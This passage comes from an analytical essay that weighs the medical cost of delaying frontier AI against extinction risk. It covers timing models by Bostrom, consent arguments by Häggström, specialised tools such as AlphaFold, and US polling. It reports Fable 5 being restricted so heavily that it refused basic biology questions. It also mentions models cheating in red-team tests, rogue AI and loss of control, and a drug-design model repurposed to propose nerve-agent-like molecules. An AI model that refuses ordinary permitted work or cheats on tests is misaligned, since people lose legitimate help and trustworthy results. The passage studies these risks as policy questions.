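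The criticism is not entirely fair to Amodei, who discusses trials, scarce data and distribution at length. But Kapoor and his colleagues are right that people who point out that clinical trials are slow often don't ask how to make them faster. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work, which is another reason not to infer too much from results in mathematics.

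A tool can perform much worse in practice than in tests. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

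Obstacles like these slow cures more than harm, because a drug company must wait for a regulator's approval and a terrorist or a misaligned AI will not. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right about the pace of institutional change, delaying AI causes fewer deaths than the most optimistic medical forecasts imply.

Their position also suggests other places to look for improvements. In the invented example, if faster trials raised the chance of getting treatments through in time from 50% to 75%, the overall chance of cures would rise from 14.4% to 21.6% without making extinction any more likely. Kapoor and his colleagues consider defences against misuse and rogue AI the most neglected kind of protection. If better defences reduced the chance that a failure kills everyone from 25% to 10%, the overall chance of extinction would fall from 3% to 1.2%, and the cures would arrive no later.

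## Could the benefits be had without the most dangerous systems?

Better defences and faster trials would help whether or not companies build more powerful AI, and many cures might not need it. People most want to slow *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose AI at any given time. If narrower tools or existing models can find the same treatments, slowing frontier models delays fewer cures.

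If frontier AI would make medical progress k times as fast as ordinary research, and narrower tools make it j times as fast during the wait, a one-year delay postpones cures by:

1 − j/k years

| Medical progress during the delay | If frontier AI would bring 3 times the usual speed | If frontier AI would bring 10 times the usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 8 months | 10.8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 6 months | 10.2 months |
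| Twice as fast | 4 months | 9.6 months |

If narrower tools doubled the pace of medical progress, they would halve the harm of delaying frontier AI, assuming slow clinical trials limited frontier AI to a threefold speedup. If frontier AI instead brought the tenfold speedup Amodei describes, narrower tools would remove only about a ninth of the harm. They are therefore a good substitute only if frontier AI would do much less for medicine than its developers hope.

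### Specialised scientific AI

The best-known specialised system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 contest, its predictions had a median score of 92 out of 100, making them about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

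Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains why this success is hard to repeat. Biologists had spent half a century collecting protein structures in a standard format, DeepMind knew exactly what the system should produce, and laboratories could check the answers. Cancer researchers have no equivalent collection. Much of the data they need does not exist yet, and some will accumulate only as patients age. A treatment could also be anything from a pill to living cells.

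Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, finds hope in successes like AlphaFold. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says that medical AI is already advancing through small models that scientists train on carefully chosen data. Her examples include reading mammograms, predicting whether a drug will be toxic and helping surgeons check that they have removed a whole tumour. She wants more money for such tools and for basic biology.

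She points out that companies are spending more than $540 billion on advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026, compared with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. The comparison is uneven, since the AI spending serves the whole economy and drug companies also pay for cancer research. Investors who gave up on data centres would not necessarily fund biology instead.

Javorsky also argues that biology has no basic rules for an AI to learn from, and that no computer could simulate even a minute of a human body from physics. This may be true, but AlphaFold learned patterns from examples instead of simulating the physics of protein folding, and a more general system might do the same with messier data.

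Mammography provides some of the strongest evidence for the benefits of a narrow tool. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned each woman's scans to be read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. Radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, so deaths will fall by less than detection rises.

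Even a large improvement in screening would prevent few deaths compared with a treatment for ageing. Breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year worldwide. If AI screening prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save about 67,000 lives a year, roughly a thousandth of the 62 million lost to all causes.

Specialised tools can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described taking a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and making it seek them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, that might be as deadly as chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Such a model cannot pursue plans of its own, though, so the danger comes from people misusing it. Replacing general agents with specialised tools therefore does more to prevent a loss of control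 than to prevent misuse.

### Emma Pierson's case for waiting

In June 2026 Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for slower AI development in the Atlantic article *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 when she wrote the article and had just had her ovaries removed. Amodei had been her mentor when they both worked on detecting cancer with AI, long before he co-founded Anthropic.

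She nevertheless hoped that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would disappoint. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because it learns best where it can experiment freely and see the results at once, as in chess or programming, and doctors can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists haven't yet made full use of the AI they have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe what they want in plain English and a chatbot does the rest. A pause on new models would leave those tools in place.

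Pierson would welcome powerful AI if it affected only cancer research, but she objects that society is unprepared for its other effects. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait for medical progress to give people more time to deal with lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

Pierson's essay makes two separate claims, that a cure is unlikely to come soon and that waiting for one is worthwhile. The more confident she is of the first, the less she expects to lose by waiting. Someone whose cancer has already spread might agree with everything she says about clinical trials and still want to take even a small chance of a faster cure. Her scepticism also relies partly on a survey in which AI experts expected slower progress than company leaders did, and experts have recently underestimated AI.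 GPT-6 did not disappoint, but its successes were in mathematics and programming, as one would expect from her argument.

Slow Boring's *Can AI cure cancer* observes that Amodei's hopes for a cure rely on recursive self-improvement, the same process that led him to call for a slowdown. If he is right that a cure needs it, patients can't get the cure he hopes for without the development he most wants to slow.

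### Can general AI be useful without being dangerous?

Barnett thinks the search for a safer substitute is mistaken. When a reader suggested speeding up systems like AlphaFold while slowing language models, he replied that AlphaFold would do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of work. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because scanners depend on other industries, such as liquid helium production. He expects cures for cancer and ageing to need a similar build-up across the economy, which he thinks only general agents could greatly accelerate. He also argues that the same qualities make these agents both useful and risky, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

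He and Ege Erdil give the economic evidence in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that growth, or a fifth, to formal research and development. They attribute about half to more and better equipment, and most of the rest to sources such as better management and learning on the job.

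They also reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. The other four of the most important tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

Their figures measure economic output, which is a poor guide to lives saved. A cheap vaccine can prevent many deaths while adding little to national income. The MRI example is a better argument, but today's researchers can already draw on a vast industrial economy. For example, existing companies could supply most of what Moderna needed to make its Covid-19 vaccine.

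Erdil and Barnett's argument also supports stopping short of superintelligence. If most of the gain comes from automating ordinary jobs, AI about as capable as an ordinary worker could deliver much of it. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of these jobs before it can fully replace researchers. A government could allow that automation and still restrict attempts to build AI much more capable than people. However, large numbers of ordinary agents can also do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

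Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model supports Barnett's view that usefulness and danger go together. Pierson recounts that the company feared people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it altogether.

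More selective methods may sacrifice fewer of the benefits. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents relevant to biological weapons from the training data of a fairly small language model. This did not reduce the model's performance on other subjects, and extensive attempts to train the model on the dangerous material failed. The model could still use such information when someone included it in a question.

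Barnett is probably right that nobody can make a powerful agent harmless without limiting what it does. But the low cheating rates of some very capable models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers can remove a good deal of the danger before they need such limits.

### Building defences first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the policy of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later extended the idea to substitutes, which do the same job as a risky technology with less danger, such as solar power in place of coal. Specialised medical AI would be one such substitute.

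Buterin's version is *d/acc*, which he introduced in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defence, though also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to build technologies, such as secure software, air filters and rapid vaccine production, that make attacks harder without giving a government or company control over everyone else. In 2025 he also suggested that, if milder rules failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

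Some of these defences need no AI. In 2022 British and American researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and switched on lamps that emit far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for people. The lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98% within five minutes. The experiment did not measure whether people caught fewer infections.

Software security is harder to separate from general AI. In the 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software and correctly fixed 61%. But the systems relied on general language models from the leading companies.

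Defences against other catastrophes are mainly a reply to the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to protect it from them. They would do little for someone dying of cancer or old age, so they can't replace the medical benefits.

### Saving the same lives without AI

Faster trials can save lives with drugs that already exist. In March 2020 researchers in Britain began RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments that kept paperwork to a minimum and enrolled patients in ordinary hospitals. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. England's health service estimated that the drug had saved a million lives worldwide by March 2021.

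Trial reform could strengthen the case for faster AI. Suppose narrower tools double the speed of medical progress and frontier AI would triple it. Delaying frontier AI by a year would then postpone cures by four months. If reform raised those speeds to three and six times the current rate, the same delay would postpone cures by six months, although reform would still help patients with or without frontier AI.

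Many deaths could be prevented without any new discovery. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year. High blood pressure contributes to about ten million deaths a year, and only about one in five people with the condition have it under control, although the pills are cheap. In England, women who had been offered the HPV vaccine at 12 or 13 had a cervical cancer rate 87% lower than that of earlier generations of women at the same age.

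A supporter of faster AI can fairly reply that governments could pay for all this and also build AI quickly. But anyone who slows AI could also make up for some of the harm. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the most effective programmes, such as malaria prevention, save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, offsetting the half a million deaths that a three-day delay might cause would cost $2.5 billion, less than half a percent of this year's spending on AI. Spending could not offset a year's delay in the same way, because the cheapest opportunities would run out long before saving 62 million people.

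### If treatments for ageing came first

An effective treatment for ageing would change the argument much more, because fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, halving the death rate before launch lengthens the best wait from about 11 years to about 19. If ordinary medicine reduced the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, superintelligence would not lengthen people's lives, and the only reason to launch it would be a better quality of life.

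Bostrom tests this last possibility in his fuller model, which includes discounting and a better life after the launch. The table gives the best length of pause if AGI is available now and safety work slows over time.

| Starting launch risk | Death rate stays at 2.5% (3% discount rate) | Death rate falls to 0.07% (3% discount rate) | Death rate falls to 0.07% (1.5% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
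| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 34 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 25 years | 41 years |

At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, the best length for a pause stays the same even if death nearly disappears. In this scenario, safety work slows sharply after 1.3 years, and people who discount the future still want the better life soon.

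The forum user DaystarEld objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary research is to produce a life-extending treatment. Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety progress but considers earlier life extension only as a variation on his main results. DaystarEld says those results therefore assume almost no chance of such a treatment, an assumption that fits someone over 60 with cancer better than a 30-year-old who might live to see one.

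In his replies to readers, Bostrom says that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause late rather than early. Progress has indeed been slow. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, and global life expectancy rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019 partly because fewer children died.

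A probability is easy to add to the basic model. Let h be the chance per year that ordinary medicine defeats ageing. The best risk at which to launch becomes:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + h)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. The chance of a treatment has the same effect as faster safety work, since both improve people's prospects if they wait. If h is 1%, the chance of a treatment within 40 years is about one in three. When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the chance of a treatment lowers the risk at which it is best to launch only from 6.1% to 5.6%, so someone starting from a 20% risk should wait about a year longer.

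The omission matters much more if safety work is slow. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the same chance of a treatment lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 39% to 25%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait grows from about 25 years to nearly 70, though both waits are too long because the calculation ignores that people age while they wait. DaystarEld's objection is therefore strongest for those who think AI is very dangerous and will be slow to make safe.

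## Who may accept this risk on everyone's behalf?

A few companies decide how quickly to build advanced AI, but a failed launch of superintelligence would kill billions of people who had no say in the decision. Even if a launch would lengthen lives on average, its developers might have no right to risk everyone else's life.

### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi waiting at a canal as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but launching it would endanger eight billion people rather than the four in the taxi, and nobody can calculate the odds. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas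 AI developers have not asked the people they would endanger.

Doctors may not operate on a patient who refuses. Häggström accepts that this rule, *informed consent*, can't simply extend to projects that affect everyone, because any one person could then block them. He wants collective consent instead, given through elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent.

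A majority vote would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no and on more than two billion children. A pause raises a similar problem, since the people who would die waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait. If a pause also needed majority consent, companies could carry on until the world held a vote, and there is currently no way to hold one. Häggström's demand makes more sense for a launch than for a pause, because extinction is irreversible. Voters can end a pause, though too late for people who have already died waiting.

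Agreeing to one launch is also different from agreeing to a series. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might prevent other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

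Häggström knows of one earlier case in which a small group took such a risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged this very unlikely, though their report still recommended further work, and the project went ahead in secret.

### What people want besides long lives

Häggström doubts that most people would accept Bostrom's gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and refuse even a 1% chance. He considers it paternalistic to launch the AI anyway on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests.

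Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He argued that the decision to have heart surgery should depend on the patient's own wishes, but Bostrom's calculation leaves the comparable decision about AI to a planner who counts years of healthy life. People also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them.

Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor an earlier launch as well as a later one. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This is a reasonable answer about families, but nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. One commenter doubted that this wish is strong, since birth rates are falling around the world, but people can want small families and still want humanity to continue.

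Some people don't want the much longer life that AI might make possible. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not choose treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 38% said they would. Many might change their minds if such treatments existed and kept their friends young too. Still, in his model, Bostrom counts 1,400 more years of life as a huge benefit to everyone, including people who say they would refuse them.

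Häggström declined to give a calculation of his own when asked, because he thinks the uncertainties are so large that the numbers would add no substance to the argument. He also won't say how much risk he would accept, except that it is far below the present level, which he puts in double-digit percentages. His position is clear about today's race but gives little guidance once the risk has fallen to, say, 1%.

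### Killing 97% of humanity

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. A footnote in Bostrom's paper adds that this figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader thought the footnote undermined the whole argument, because the model then treats two bargains as equally good:

- There is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years.
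- A lottery picks 97% of people, who certainly die, and the other 3% live another 1,400 years.

Each person can expect 42 more years under either bargain, compared with 40 under neither. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second bargain horrible. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations will think the first is worse, as in Jones's comparison of extinction with a disease that spares most people. Anyone who rejects the second bargain should therefore reject the first too.

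Bostrom answered that the model can be used only to work out when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable on that basis would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. A lottery also produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in themselves.

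His first point is fair, but the reader replied that the more detailed models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. The equivalent lottery would kill 2.6 billion people. Using the world's actual death rate lowers the best launch risk to about 12%, which still corresponds to nearly a billion deaths. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing also helps a government that leaves developers alone more than it helps the developers, who would launch the system themselves.

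But the lottery comparison does not rule out every risk. The oral polio vaccine paralyses about one child for every few million doses. Governments knew this and gave billions of doses anyway, because the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused. The objection is very strong when the launch risk is 32% and much weaker when it is one in a million. Häggström calculates that even the smaller risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he will not call it forbidden on that basis alone.

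### Does a pause harm the sick?

Barnett argues that a government that forces companies to stop work on a cure harms the people who die without it. He compares the government to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent a life-saving operation. He considers forcing others to stop very different from choosing not to work on the cure oneself.

A critic replied that the use of force does not determine whether someone has been harmed. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. If someone forces a scientist to retire, the victim is the scientist, not the people her discoveries might have saved. They had no right to research she had not yet done, and most of us would say that the disease killed them. By contrast, a factory whose pollution gives people cancer does harm them. The critic did not object to Barnett saying that regulation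 leads to loss of life, but thought the word "harm" unfairly implied that regulators would be to blame for the deaths. Barnett answered that if someone blocked the cure for his cancer, he would die whatever people called it.

Philosophers have argued about this distinction for decades. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a doctor with a single large dose of a scarce drug. In her view, the doctor may give it to five patients who each need a fifth of it, even though a sixth patient who needs all of it will die. But the doctor may not kill a healthy person to make a serum that would save five others. One person dies and five live in both cases, so Foot concluded that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

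James Rachels disagreed in 1975. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in planning to do the same, finds the boy already drowning by accident, and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

How the distinction applies to AI depends on who stops the work. A company that pauses its own research is only withholding help. A government that stops a willing company is preventing a rescue, like someone who holds back a lifeguard. Barnett is right that this is usually worse than doing nothing. But rescuers may not put everyone else in danger. Police can stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside then dies. So whether a pause wrongs the sick depends largely on how dangerous the AI is.

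If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, a one-year delay needs to lower the probability of extinction by only 0.075 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.75. But if preventing a rescue is as bad as killing, a one-year delay imposed by a government ban must still lower it by 0.75 points.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Some people would gain more from an early launch than others. Suppose the choice is to launch now or never, and a successful launch would give everyone another 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching would raise each person's expected years, first if life would be no better afterwards and then if it would be twice as good.

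| Age | Years left without a launch | Highest risk if life is no better | Highest risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 30 | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 60 | 40% | 70% |

The last column also shows why someone whose life is hard now could reasonably accept more risk than someone who is comfortable. Young, healthy people also have time to wait for a safer launch.

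Self-interest alone could lead a majority to reject a launch that would be optimal in Bostrom's model. The world's typical adult is in their early forties, with perhaps a 0.25% chance of dying in the next year. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's timing formula such a person should wait until the risk is below about 1.7%. The threshold in his model of the whole population is 19%. A person's threshold would rise with age, but most people voting today would probably choose to wait.

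A vote counts a dying patient and a healthy student equally, though the patient has far more to lose from a delay. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and sick may die before a later, safer launch.

Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more time to wait because they have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. This is doubtful for some countries, since his own method of estimating remaining years gives about 44 for India and 35 for Japan. Within a country, however, poor people usually die younger.

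The poor would also share fully in the risk but might not share fully in the cures. Someone with 40 years left who is sure to gain 60 more should accept a risk of up to 60%. If the treatment has only an even chance of reaching them, the limit falls to 43%. Another commenter feared a worse outcome, in which whoever controlled a superintelligence would permanently dominate everyone else. People with little power now would have the most to fear from that.

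Developers have their own reasons to hurry. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain exceptional profits and glory. This incentive strengthens the case for letting other people share in the decision.

### Is seventy years enough?

Prioritarians also have to decide whether the old are worse off because they have fewer years left, or the young because they have lived fewer. Bostrom doubts that the years someone has already lived should count. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim, since both would otherwise die at the same age.

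The "full cup" view is a bigger threat to Bostrom's argument. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little, as a full cup gains nothing from more water. On this view, the young are worse off than people who have already reached 70. An early launch could also deprive the young of the normal lifespan they would probably have had anyway. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be significantly later if this view were correct.

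He rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. A treatment that restored youth would remove most of these. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

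The study is good evidence that life remains valuable after 80, but it can't show whether a 900th year would be. Bostrom also distinguishes the full cup from the "fair innings" view. On that view, fairness gives a 20-year-old a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to another century, even if the 80-year-old would benefit enormously from it. His reply to the full cup doesn't answer this argument, which favours caution whenever a launch would put the young at serious risk.

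### What do Americans tell pollsters?

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

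The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

A pause is popular too, at least as pollsters have described it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed temporarily pausing AI that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

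The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slowdown, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. International bodies were among respondents' top choices to decide how such AI should develop.

Some polls show support for a halt, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances. These results need not conflict, because many people may support both a temporary pause and eventual development.

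The polls make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to the present pace, but they don't show what people would choose if they knew what was at stake on both sides. The Verasight question, for instance, included stronger regulation as a reason to pause, but not the possibility that cures might arrive later as a result. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short of the majority Häggström wants.
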